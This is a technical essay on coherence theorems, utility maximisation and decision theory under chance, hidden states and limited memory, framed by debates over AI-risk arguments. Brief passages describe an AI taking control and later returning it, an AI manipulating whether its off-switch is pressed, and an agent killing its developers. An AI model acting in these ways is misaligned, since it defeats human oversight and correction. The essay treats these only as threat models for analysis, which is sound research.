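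Byrnes hopes to build AI systems of this mixed kind. In his sketch, an AI scores each plan on how many paperclips there will ultimately be and on whether "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores. He argues that no ranking of distant final states can express the second criterion, because an AI that cared only about humans being in control at the end could take over now and hand power back later. A commenter warned that caring about the whole course of events is not automatically safe either, since an AI that wants its shutdown to coincide with someone pressing the off-switch has a reason to manipulate whether anyone presses it.

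Byrnes discussed whether such a mixture would last as the agent became more capable in a reply to the forum post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, where a "VNM-agent" is one that always maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function. He had seen no good argument for the hypothesis that even a weak concern for the distant future would eventually override an agent's other concerns. An agent that cares about being helpful would use its present standards to judge a plan to stop caring, and would rate the plan poorly.

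He did accept a competitive version of the worry. Other things equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. He called this self-evident because he defined "outcompete" as having more effect on the distant future. One respondent questioned whether this is what we would ordinarily call winning. A mind that only wants to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. It would get its map, but the world would fill up with minds whose values differ from its own.

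### The pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when the practical question is which behaviour is likely. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits it.

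Her main example is an assistant program that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then switches to evenings only for $1 off, so you now pay $6 and can't go in the mornings. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its internal workings favour your having a membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to.

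Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: agents may reform themselves, their makers may reform them, and coherent agents may beat incoherent ones. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the original with its conflicts removed. For example, a creature that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen is much more likely to settle on valuing the red ball at twelve blue ones than to start caring intensely about one exact sequence of trades. A reformed agent also wastes less, so it will tend to pursue its goals more forcefully.

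An agent that consistently pays $15 for a ball on Tuesdays and $10 on other days has no such internal pressure to change. Its owner might still object, because an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a ball won't want the agent to pay $15 for one on a Tuesday.

This is a more plausible link between coherence and goals than any based on the theorems alone, but it rests on guesses about how reform works, as Grace acknowledges. She notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. It is also unclear what counts as a preference inside a machine, as distinct from its behaviour. One response to her essay argued that this conceptual problem matters more than the shift from certainty to probability.

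*Agency and Coherence* gives a version of the argument based on selection. It considers replicators whose random reflexes each turn one kind of situation into another. Some replicators keep returning to situations they have already left. Those that never undo their own work reach useful situations more reliably, so they reproduce more. Once coherent agents exist, they can also exploit the incoherent ones.

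A commenter pointed out that this works only if coherence takes few extra resources. In the commenter's example, a coherent agent takes one unit of time per step, while a sloppy agent takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move on 1% of steps. If a single incoherent move makes the sloppy agent lose, it still wins more than half the time in tasks of up to 68 steps, since 0.99⁶⁸ is just over one half. If incoherent moves do less damage, it keeps its advantage in longer tasks. The calculation doesn't apply if the coherent agent can exploit those moves, a possibility the commenter acknowledged.

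### "More like a utility maximizer"

The same dispute came up again in September 2025 in the forum thread *What do people mean when they say…*, which was about what it would mean for an AI to come closer to maximising utility. The opening post considered someone who prefers to hold a red apple on odd hours and a green one on even hours. You can take this person's money by charging for the right swap every hour, but paying is irrational only if they care about money and their taste in apples is not allowed to depend on the time.

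The poster rejected several answers. Simplicity doesn't help, since wanting valuable coins is no less rational than wanting large ones. Counting violated axioms doesn't give a scale, since there are only four axioms. The poster preferred to combine consistency over time with robustness to small, arbitrary-seeming changes in the situation. If consistency alone were enough, the old chess computer Deep Blue would be as rational as Stockfish, a far stronger modern program, if each wanted to play the moves it plays.

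One respondent referred the poster to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, and agreed that on this view a "reasonable" utility function is a non-myopic one, which values some future state of the world. This resolves the apple example, because the swapping can maximize a utility function with rewards at every hour but not one that values only the final state, provided that money left at the end counts for something. But the reply doesn't answer the poster's question about degree. The toy theorem only sorts policies into those that fit some non-uniform values and those that don't, and both chess programs could easily be in the same group.

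Another participant objected to the whole exercise. He said that which fruit he takes from his bowl of cherries, plums and oranges depends on what he has eaten recently, so he has no preference among fruits for anyone to discover. "Behaviour reveals nothing, without the motive," he concluded. This goes too far, because behaviour can still rule out some values. His choices may be consistent if we include his recent meals in the state, but if an agent always swaps, no set of values for the food it ends up with can explain this unless the values are equal.

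In a later exchange under Shah's post, one commenter argued that training settles the issue in practice. Reinforcement learning based on later outcomes would penalize a system that runs in circles, and so would "crush out" any preference for circular histories. Another replied that the argument for danger has two parts, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent of this kind is dangerous. This commenter accepted training on outcomes as a good reason to believe the first part, but said that it is a fact about how people build AI and does not follow from coherence.

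If so, people could also build something else. In May 2026 a contributor to the forum turned Shah's construction into a design. Developers would start with an agent that maximises trading profits, then train a second agent to copy it whenever the copied action would be legal and otherwise to make no trade. The second agent maximises a utility function over actions, and it will pass up profit to stay within the law. The contributor guessed that this would take about two training runs instead of one, and admitted that it would not help if the first agent were capable enough to kill the developers before they had made the copy.

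## Adding error, chance, hidden states and limited memory

We can drop the toy theorem's assumptions of exact optimality, certainty and full observation one at a time, while keeping the rule that only the final state has value. Allowing error is the easiest change, though it can make the theorem's conclusion very weak.

### Small errors

Suppose that from every state, at every time, the policy ends in a final state worth at most e less than the best one it could have reached. Then each arrow from X to Y (X chosen when Y was available) requires only V(X) ≥ V(Y) − e, instead of V(X) ≥ V(Y).

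The errors add up along a path. If it takes three arrows to get from X to Y, then X can be worth as much as 3e less than Y. Let D be the most arrows needed to get from one final state to another by the shortest path. If every final state can be reached from every other, no two values can differ by more than D × e. Wentworth and Lorell's post does not contain this bound, but it follows directly from the arrows, and no smaller bound would be correct. Suppose it takes D arrows to get from final state A to final state B, and give every final state a value of e times its distance from A. Following one more arrow adds at most one to the distance, so every inequality holds.

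The agent that always swaps its food reaches the bound. With the earlier values (cookie 2, carrot 1, pizza 3), no swap loses more than 1, so e is 1. The longest shortest path has two arrows, so the bound is 2, which equals the difference in value between pizza and carrot.

Wentworth and Lorell write that their theorem "extends pretty easily to approximate optimality". If an agent sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, the values of A and B can then differ by at most e instead of having to be equal. They think the complaint that coherence theorems cover only perfect agents mostly reflects ignorance. The extension is as easy as they say, but how much it rules out depends on the arrows.

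In their example, an agent can move from any state to any other and always stays put. An arrow leads directly from every final state to every other, so D is 1 and the values can differ by at most e. An agent whose errors are at most 1% of the gap between its best and worst outcomes could not behave like this.

Suppose there is a ring of 100 final states, and an agent with one move left can keep its state or swap it for the next one round. The agent always swaps. D is 99, so the values can differ by as much as 99e. Let state 1 be worth 0, state 2 worth 99, state 3 worth 98, and so on down to state 100, which is worth 1. The swap from state 1 gains 99 and every other swap loses 1. The agent's swaps form a circle, yet none loses more than about 1% of the 99-point gap between the best and worst states. If the agent starts in a random state, it does only 0.99 points worse on average than the best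 policy. The exact theorem rules out this policy unless all states have equal value, but an allowance of just over 1% of the gap permits it.

The bound gives a partial answer to the forum's question about what it means to be more or less like a utility maximiser. If a policy fits only uniform values exactly, then 1/D is the smallest error, as a share of the gap between best and worst, at which any other values fit. This error is 1 for the agent that stays put, 1/2 for the one that swaps its food and 1/99 for the ring. The apple avoider needs no allowance for error even though it draws only one distinction among its outcomes, so the size of the error measures how consistent an agent is, not how many things it cares about.

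Errors also make the shortcut of checking one move at a time less reliable. Suppose no single departure from a policy would gain more than 1 point in the number game. Ten departures in a row could still gain 10, so the policy may be 10 points short of the best. Wentworth and Lorell mention that the total error might be a sum over time steps.

### Chance with known odds

Now let actions have random results, with probabilities that both the agent and the observer know. From any state and time, following the policy gives a lottery over final states. Making one different move and then going back to the policy gives another. Call their probabilities P and Q. The policy maximises expected value exactly when, for every state, time and alternative move,

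Σ P(X)V(X) ≥ Σ Q(X)V(X), summed over the final states X.

The observer knows P and Q, so this is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown values. As before, we only need to check single departures, because we can work backwards from the last move. Without chance, P gives one final state for certain and Q gives another, so each inequality is an arrow.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover an agent's rewards from its behaviour, have used inequalities like these for a long time. In 2000 Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out the result with a proof. The agent in it collects rewards for ever, and a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one,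 for some γ below 1. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

Rπ − Ra + γ(Tπ − Ta)(I − γTπ)⁻¹Rπ ≥ 0 in every state.

Rπ lists the immediate reward in each state for following the policy, and Ra lists the immediate reward for taking action a. Tπ and Ta hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γTπ)⁻¹Rπ is the total discounted reward for following the policy from then on. The inequality therefore means that switching to a for one step does not gain more reward now than it loses later.

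A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, just as uniform values always satisfy the toy theorem. Infinitely many other reward functions also satisfy it. Choi and Kim choose among them by looking for rewards that make the policy outperform its alternatives by a large total margin, with a penalty for using many non-zero rewards.

This work assumes that the agent is good at something and asks what. A coherence theorem asks when the only possible answer is "nothing". If rewards can depend on actions, that never happens. With values on final states only, the policy fits nothing but uniform values exactly when two conditions hold:

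1. We can give each comparison a positive weight so that the weighted total of what the agent takes equals the weighted total of what it refuses.
2. No non-uniform values make every comparison a tie.

Neither the post nor Choi and Kim's paper states this, but the proof is short. Suppose both conditions hold and some values fit. By the first condition, the agent's gains from all its choices, with these weights, add up to zero. None of the gains is negative, so they are all zero. Every comparison is then a tie, and by the second condition the values are uniform. Conversely, if the second condition fails, the values that make every comparison a tie fit the policy. If the first fails, Stiemke's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities from 1915, guarantees values that fit the policy and make at least one comparison strict. Such values can't be uniform. ∎

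Suppose an agent has a carrot and refuses to swap it for a closed box that holds a cookie or a pizza with equal probability. On other occasions it takes a cookie over a carrot, and a pizza over a carrot. If it maximises expected value, the carrot is worth at least the average of the other two, and each of those is worth at least as much as the carrot, so all three must be worth the same. With a weight of two on the first choice and one on each of the others, the agent takes two carrots, a cookie and a pizza, and refuses two boxes and two carrots. Two boxes contain, on average, a cookie and a pizza, so what it takes is the same, on average, as what it refuses.

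The arrows don't show this because they lead from cookie to carrot and from pizza to carrot, with no cycle. The agent never chooses a carrot over a guaranteed cookie or a guaranteed pizza. We could also draw arrows from the carrot to everything the box might contain, but then reasonable agents would fail the test. For example, an agent that refuses the box and takes a cookie over a carrot would have arrows both ways between the carrot and the cookie, even though it is optimal if the cookie is worth 2, the carrot 1 and the pizza 0.

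Chance also lets an observer infer from an agent's choices how much more it values one thing than another, as well as which it prefers. Suppose an agent prefers pizza to cookies and cookies to carrots. It keeps a cookie when offered a gamble with a 50% chance of a pizza and otherwise a carrot, but accepts when the chance of a pizza rises to 60%. If the pizza is worth 1 and the carrot 0, the cookie must be worth between 0.5 and 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility in the same way, but they assumed preferences over every possible lottery. Here the observer can use only the lotteries that the agent happens to encounter.

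Under the test, an agent may break ties either way, so even the Allais pattern of choices between $1 million and $5 million passes. If getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 0.9 and $5 million has utility 1, both comparisons are exact ties. The pattern contradicts expected utility only if at least one of the preferences is strict.

With errors, we subtract e from the right-hand side of each inequality, and a small linear program gives the largest possible gap between two values. Chance can make this gap much larger than the arrows would suggest, so choices with small errors can be consistent with almost any attitude to rare outcomes. Suppose the box contains a cookie with probability q, where q is at most 1/2, and otherwise a pizza. The agent makes the same three choices as before, each time losing at most e. The values of the three foods can then differ by as much as 2e/q,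 which is 4e when q is 1/2 and 200e when q is 1%. In the second case, the cookie can be worth 199e more than the carrot, and the pizza e less than the carrot. The box is then worth only e more than the carrot, so an agent that refuses the box loses only e by giving up a 1% chance of the cookie.

### States the agent cannot see

Wentworth and Lorell say that hiding part of the state "completely destroys the proof", because it no longer makes sense to give values to earlier states. Suppose an agent has a carrot and can swap it for a closed box, which is equally likely to hold a pizza or a cookie. The agent can sniff the box first, which lets it identify the food correctly 80% of the time. The pizza is worth 1, the carrot 0.6 and the cookie 0.

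The table of values in the original proof gives each state the value of the best outcome that the agent can reach from it. This is 1 if the box holds a pizza and 0.6 if it holds a cookie, because the agent can keep the carrot. The average is 0.8, but an agent that can't see into the box can't achieve this. If it doesn't sniff, its best option is to keep the carrot, for 0.6. If it sniffs and swaps only when it smells pizza, it gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Sniffing is therefore worth 0.1, but the table gives it no value, because sniffing does not change what is in the box or which foods the agent can reach.

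Reversals also no longer show inconsistency. Someone who could see into the box would find that, with a pizza inside, the agent sometimes takes the pizza and sometimes keeps the carrot, depending on whether the smell is accurate. By the toy theorem, the carrot and the pizza would then have to be worth the same to the agent. The same reasoning applies to the carrot and the cookie, so only uniform values would fit the agent's behavior, even though the agent is sensible.

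The remedy is to stop asking what the agent does in each state and to ask what it does after each *history*, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. A history determines a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. Levine describes the update in two steps. The agent first works out how its last action may have changed the hidden state, and then applies Bayes's rule to the new observation. In symbols, if b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(y | s′) is the probability of observing y in s′, then the new probability of s′ is proportional to

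O(y | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over the old states s.

The contents of the box don't change, so only the second step matters. After one smell of pizza, the probability of a pizza is 80%. If the second sniff is an independent test, another smell of pizza raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. One smell of pizza and one of cookie, in either order, bring it back to 50%.

These last two histories are different, but the best decision is the same after both. More generally, as Choi and Kim explain, the belief state sums up everything in the history that matters for choosing well. A partially observable problem is therefore an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, and chance determines the next one with known probabilities.

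So the linear test for chance applies again, with histories in place of states. For each possible history and each alternative action, we compare the lottery over final states from following the policy with the lottery from departing once. Both are averages over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. If the agent swaps on a smell of pizza and keeps its carrot on a smell of cookie, then

0.8 × pizza + 0.2 × cookie ≥ carrot ≥ 0.2 × pizza + 0.8 × cookie.

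With the pizza at 1 and the cookie at 0, any value for the carrot from 0.2 to 0.8 fits. Suppose that when the box is open, the same agent takes a carrot over a pizza and a cookie over a carrot. Then the cookie is worth at least as much as the pizza, but the two inequalities above require the pizza to be worth at least as much as the cookie, so all three must have the same value. The condition with the positive weights also carries over, since its proof doesn't depend on the agent seeing the state.

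Even with histories added, values still belong to the food the agent ends up with. Many histories end with a pizza, and the pizza is worth the same after all of them. If values instead belonged to states that record the whole history, the earlier problem would return, and the theorem would not constrain any policy with a real choice.

The repair works only if the observer knows the agent's probabilities. If the agent thinks that the smell is right only 60% of the time, its decision to swap implies that it values the carrot at 0.6 or less, instead of 0.8 or less. An observer who doesn't know the probabilities would have to work them out together with the agent's values, which is harder. The repair also needs a last time step. Without one, an optimal strategy may need unlimited memory, and *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) notes that in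 general no algorithm can decide whether a given strategy is optimal.

### Storing information in the world

The third requirement is perfect memory. The toy agent has no memory apart from the state. This isn't a problem as long as the agent can see the state. Wentworth and Lorell point out that when it can't, it may store information in the world.

Suppose a prize is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. A sign shows the agent which door, but the agent forgets this before it opens one. The agent can also turn a lamp on or off, and will still see the lamp when it chooses a door. If it turns the lamp on for left and off for right, and then opens the door the lamp indicates, it always wins. Without the lamp, it wins half the time.

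The value of having the lamp on when the prize is on the left depends on how the agent will read the lamp. It is worth nothing if the agent reads on as right and off as left, although that convention works just as well as the opposite one. To switch conventions, the agent must change both how it sets the lamp and how it reads it, because if it changes only one, it always loses.

This undermines the practice of checking single departures. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) gives an example in which someone chooses a password, L or R, and must later repeat it without remembering the choice. Using L twice yields a payoff of 1, using R twice yields 2, and a mismatch yields 0. The policy "L, then L" is not the best, but changing either choice alone makes it worse. An agent with perfect memory can't get stuck this way. Its policy would specify what to do after choosing R. The right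 choice there is to repeat R, so the test would show that choosing R in the first place is better.

For forgetful agents, the linear inequalities are still necessary but no longer sufficient. Every set of values can satisfy them even when the policy is optimal only for uniform values, as in the following example, which is similar to Rubinstein's. An agent presses one of three buttons, forgets which, and presses again. Two presses of the cookie button produce a cookie, and two presses of the pizza button produce a pizza. Any other combination produces one or the other on a fair coin flip. The agent presses the blank button both times. Changing one press still leaves a coin flip, so every set of values satisfies the inequalities, which test only one press at a time. But if one food is worth more than the other, the agent would do better to press that food's button twice, so its policy is optimal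 only for uniform values.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make it best to sometimes take one action and sometimes another in the same situation. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he misses both, he will spend the night at a motel (worth 1). The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

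If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. He can't plan to continue once and then exit, because he has to follow the same rule at both intersections. But he can randomise. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

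This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a coin at each intersection gives 1.25, which also beats both plans that don't use chance.

In the toy theorem, an agent that takes both of two options from the same situation shows that they are equally good. Here the driver is right to mix two plans that are not equally good, since always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. Only the single moves at an intersection are tied. He reaches the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so when he comes to an intersection, the chance that it is the first is 0.6. Rubinstein calculates the value of each move if the driver assumes he will follow his plan at the other intersection. Exiting gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6.

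This tie tells an observer something about the driver's values. Let the first exit be worth a, home b and the motel c. A little calculus, which the paper does not include, shows that if the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

p = (b − a) / (2(b − c)).

If the driver continues two-thirds of the time, getting home instead of taking the wrong exit must be worth 4/3 as much to him as getting home instead of staying at the motel. His choices reveal this ratio because he randomises. Nothing else happens by chance, so if he weren't absent-minded, his choices would reveal at most how he ranks the three outcomes.

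Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in a puzzle about timing. Suppose the driver leaves the bar planning to continue and reaches an intersection. He thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for his plan. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing and his preferences are the same. The puzzle persists if he can randomise. If he assigns a probability of 0.6 to being at the first intersection, he would now choose to continue with probability 1/3 from here on, instead of the 2/3 he had planned.

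Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but there is no paradox or inconsistency. The calculation with 1/3 lets the driver change his rule at both intersections while using beliefs that count each visit separately, so a night on which he passes both counts twice. If he considers changing only what he does on the present visit, he has no reason to depart from the best plan, and Rubinstein reports that this is true in general. But Rubinstein does not accept this as a solution, because people can often decide now how they will act later, and an agent that assumes otherwise has no reason to switch from the worse password to the better one.

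Rubinstein's complaint is a good one about how a person should deliberate. But an observer judging whether a policy is optimal should look at its average result over many nights, and by that standard the driver should continue two-thirds of the time. A test that let him replan both visits with those beliefs would reject his best policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein also say exactly when randomising can help. If an agent can never come to the same decision point twice in one run without noticing, some plan without randomising is at least as good as any plan with it, a result they credit to an earlier paper by John Isbell. If the agent can do so, there are always some payoffs for which randomising is strictly better. Ordinary forgetting therefore doesn't make randomising useful, and the person with the password gains nothing by tossing coins. The driver's payoff contains p² because the same probability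 applies twice on one trip.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expected payoff of a forgetful agent is a polynomial in its probabilities of choosing each action, and that maximising any polynomial over such probabilities is equivalent to some forgetful agent's decision problem. In one of the paper's examples, the agent faces the same decision up to three times. It gets 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, 1 for continuing every time, and nothing otherwise. Its best policy is to continue with probability 20/27, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.83. Checking single departures amounts to checking the slope of the polynomial, which can be zero at a lower peak as well as at the highest one.

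Part of the motivation was safety testing for AI. A developer who tests an AI agent in simulation wants it to be unable to tell the simulation from the real world, so the agent must not remember whether it has been through a simulation before. Such an agent is in the same position as the driver, and randomising doesn't show that it is indifferent.

If the driver could turn on the radio after the first intersection and leave it on, he would get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such devices by assumption because they want to study forgetting on its own. The best policy can therefore depend on whether an agent can store information outside its memory.

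### A fixed number of memory states

A *finite-state controller* has limited memory, in the form of a fixed number of internal memory states. At each step, it chooses an action based on its memory state and what it observes, then updates its memory state. In an MDP, one memory state is enough to act optimally, because the agent can see everything relevant. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) notes that when part of the state is hidden, an optimal agent usually needs some memory.

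Randomising can partly make up for missing memory. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which an agent tries to reach a goal and sees only the colour of its current state. If it chooses its actions from the current colour alone and never randomises, it succeeds with probability 2/3. Randomising raises this, but never to 1. An agent that can remember the last colour, and whether it has seen an even or an odd number of blue states, always reaches the goal. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011), on some problems a controller that randomises beats every deterministic controller of the same size, but finding the best randomising controller is computationally hard.

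Choi and Kim use their inequalities to recover rewards from the behaviour of such controllers. They compare the expert's controller with versions that, from one memory state, choose a different action or different next memory states for one step and then return to the original. A controller with two memory states, two actions and two observations has 16 versions, including the controller's own choices. They point out that passing these checks is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. A complete list of inequalities would be infinite, because it would have to include alternative controllers of every size and, in principle, cover every belief the agent could have.

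We can sometimes calculate exactly how much an agent loses by having too little memory. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, consider an agent that tracks an object moving at random around a ring of K positions. The agent scores a point each time it names the right position. At the start, a beacon tells it where the object is. At each later step, it receives either another beacon, with probability q, or a report of how far the object has just moved. An agent with perfect memory can add up the movements and always be right.

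Now let the agent have only B bits of memory, which gives it 2ᴮ memory states. When it gets a report of movement, it needs to know where the object was before, and there are K equally likely answers. It can name the right position at most a fraction 2ᴮ/K of the time. If points k steps away count γᵏ as much as immediate ones, and K is a multiple of 2ᴮ, the smallest possible loss is

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K).

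With 16 positions, γ = 0.9 and an even chance of a beacon, a perfect agent scores 10. An agent with three bits of memory can score at most 7.75, and a fourth bit removes the loss. Kutay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss for POMDPs in general. It depends on how much a wrong action lowers the score, how often the agent needs to remember something, and how uncertain the agent still is about that thing given its memory and current observation.

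An observer could compare the three-bit agent with agents that have perfect memory, or only with other three-bit agents. Compared with perfect memory, it falls at least 2.25 points short out of 10 from the start, and allowing for that much error can make the test almost worthless, as it did on the ring of 100 states. Compared only with other three-bit agents, the best one makes no error, but the observer then has to know how much memory the agent has, and can no longer establish that it is optimal by checking one departure at a time.

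## Deriving probabilities as well as values

The tests for chance and hidden states work only if the observer knows how likely the agent thinks each hidden state is. A realistic theorem should derive these beliefs from the agent's choices. The oldest result of this kind is the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It takes the agent's utilities as given and derives a *prior*, the probabilities the agent assigns to the hidden states before it observes anything.

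Wald asked which rules for drawing conclusions from data are worth considering. A set of rules is a complete class if, for every rule outside the set, some rule inside dominates it across the hidden states.

### Wald's theorem

Suppose there are finitely many hidden states and finitely many policies, and the agent can also choose among the policies at random. Each policy has a known expected utility in each hidden state. Then:

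1. If no other policy or random mixture of policies dominates a policy, it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every hidden state a positive probability.
2. Conversely, if a policy maximises expected utility for such a prior, nothing dominates it.

Duanmu and Roy trace the history of the theorem from Wald onwards in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016). The usual version of the first part allows the prior to assign probability zero to some states. Cheng and Börgers prove the stronger version above in *Dominance and Optimality* (2023), and they think statisticians had not noticed it.

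For an example, put a prize worth 1 behind the left or the right door. A sign points to the correct door 80% of the time, and the agent sees the sign before it opens a door. It has four policies:

| Policy | Expected utility if the prize is on the left | Expected utility if the prize is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always open left | 1 | 0 |
| Always open right | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the sign | 0.8 | 0.8 |
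| Do the opposite of the sign | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Following the sign dominates doing the opposite. Nothing dominates the other three policies.

We can prove the first part of the theorem for two states by plotting each policy as a point, with its utility in one state on the horizontal axis and its utility in the other on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives a point on the line segment between them, so the points the agent can achieve form a polygon. A point that dominates a policy lies directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right. If the policy is undominated, such as following the sign at (0.8, 0.8), the polygon contains no such point.

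The polygon and this quarter of the plane are both convex, which means that each contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A straight line through the policy's point therefore separates them. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quarter-plane. So we can write it as

p × (horizontal utility) + (1 − p) × (vertical utility) = constant,

for some p from 0 to 1. The polygon lies on or below the line, so no achievable point has a higher value of the left-hand side. But the left-hand side is just the expected utility for an agent that gives the first state probability p. If the line is vertical or horizontal, p is 1 or 0. We can then tilt the line slightly around the policy's point without cutting into the polygon, and both probabilities become positive. With three states a plane replaces the line, and the same argument works in any number of dimensions.

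The second part is easier. If every state has a positive probability, a dominating policy would have a higher average. This can fail if some state has probability zero. An agent that is certain the prize is on the left doesn't care what it would get if the prize were on the right, so it might pass up something free in that case. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* traces the problem to the way expected utility treats events the agent does not expect: conditional on such an event, all options count as equally good. ∎

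The lines that separate the polygon from the quarter-plane at (0.8, 0.8) correspond to values of p from 0.2 to 0.8. If an agent follows the sign, we can infer that it acts as if the chance of the prize being on the left is in this range. It also acts as if it used Bayes's rule, although we assumed only that nothing dominates its policy. For example, with a prior of 0.3 for the left, a sign pointing left raises the probability to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and a sign pointing right lowers it to about 10%. In both cases the better choice is the door that the sign points to.

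The theorem needs random mixtures, as an example from Cheng and Börgers shows. If the sign is removed and the agent can take a sure consolation worth 0.4 instead of opening a door, neither door dominates the consolation, since each might be empty. But no prior makes the consolation the best choice, because the more likely door is always worth at least 0.5. A coin flip between the doors does dominate it, since the flip is worth 0.5 wherever the prize is. If the consolation is worth 0.7, nothing dominates it, and it is the best choice for any prior from 0.3 to 0.7.

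### Savage's theorem

Wald's theorem proves the first premise of the argument about advanced AI for an agent whose utilities we already know. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived the probabilities and the utilities together, but he started from axioms about preferences. In his theory, the agent ranks *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, such as "a pizza if the prize is on the left and a carrot if it is on the right". His main axioms are roughly these:

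- The agent ranks all possible acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, what that outcome is doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same way whichever state occurs.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

He also assumed that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, and that the world can be divided into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. If the agent satisfies all the axioms, it maximises expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities, and its utilities are fixed except for the choice of scale and zero point.

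We can derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets. If it would rather win a pizza when the prize is behind the left door than when it is behind the right, it thinks the left is more likely. To get a number, we can compare a bet on the left door with bets on fair coin flips. Suppose the agent prefers the bet on the left door to a bet on any five of the eight possible results of three flips, but prefers a bet on any six of them to the bet on the door. Its probability for the left door is then between 5/8 and 6/8, and using more flips narrows the range.

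Savage gets an exact prior rather than a range like Wald's, but he needs the agent's preferences over every conceivable act, including many that nobody could offer it. He also needs infinitely many states to get events that are unlikely enough. His result, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is a representation theorem, not a dominance theorem.

### A conjecture about games with hidden information

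Some of Thornley's critics thought that the theorem he was asking for followed easily from Wald's. In 2023 Valdes tried to state the desired theorem precisely in the forum post *Let's look for coherence theorems*. In the post's setup, a single player with a perfect memory plays a game that can go on forever. A hidden state, which includes the results of all future dice rolls, determines what the player observes. The hidden state and the player's actions together determine the outcome. The player prefers some outcomes to others but may be unable to rank some pairs.

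We check whether one policy dominates another by comparing their outcomes in each hidden state. The conjecture is that every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior and some utility function that agrees with the player's preferences. Unlike Wald's theorem, the conjecture does not take the player's utilities as given.

Valdes disproved the conjecture with a game about a hidden whole number. The player can pass or bet. A player who bets picks a number, losing if it is the hidden one and winning otherwise. Winning is better than passing, which is better than losing. No bet dominates passing, because any number the player picks might be the hidden one.

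But passing never maximises expected utility. Let winning be worth g more than passing, and losing l less. Infinitely many probabilities can't all be above the same positive number and still add up to 1, so some number n has a probability below g/(g + l). Betting on n is then worth

g − P(n) × (g + l)

more than passing, which is positive. ∎

With only 100 possible numbers, an agent that thinks they are all equally likely should pass if losing is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. As the range of numbers grows, losing has to be worse for passing to be optimal, and with infinitely many numbers no finite loss is bad enough.

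A commenter objected that an agent that turns down every good bet only because it might lose is passing up free money, so the definition of dominance must be too strict. Valdes replied that Wald's theorem uses this definition, and that the existence of odds is what has to be proved.

The reply does not account for the fact that Wald compares expected utilities and allows random mixtures, while the conjecture compares outcomes by rank alone. The counterexample works only because of this comparison by rank. By Wald's standard, passing is dominated. Suppose losing is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and the agent picks at random from the first 200 numbers. Whatever the hidden number is, the agent loses at most one time in 200, so on average it gains at least half the value of a win. Whatever the utilities, picking at random from a large enough range beats passing.

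Wald's theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many hidden states, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity that could be any real number from one reading with a normally distributed error, and its penalty is the square of its mistake. According to Duanmu and Roy, reporting the raw reading is undominated but is not optimal for any prior. A prior pulls the estimate towards the values to which it gives high probability. To report the raw reading, the agent would need to spread its belief evenly over the whole number line, and no probability distribution does that.

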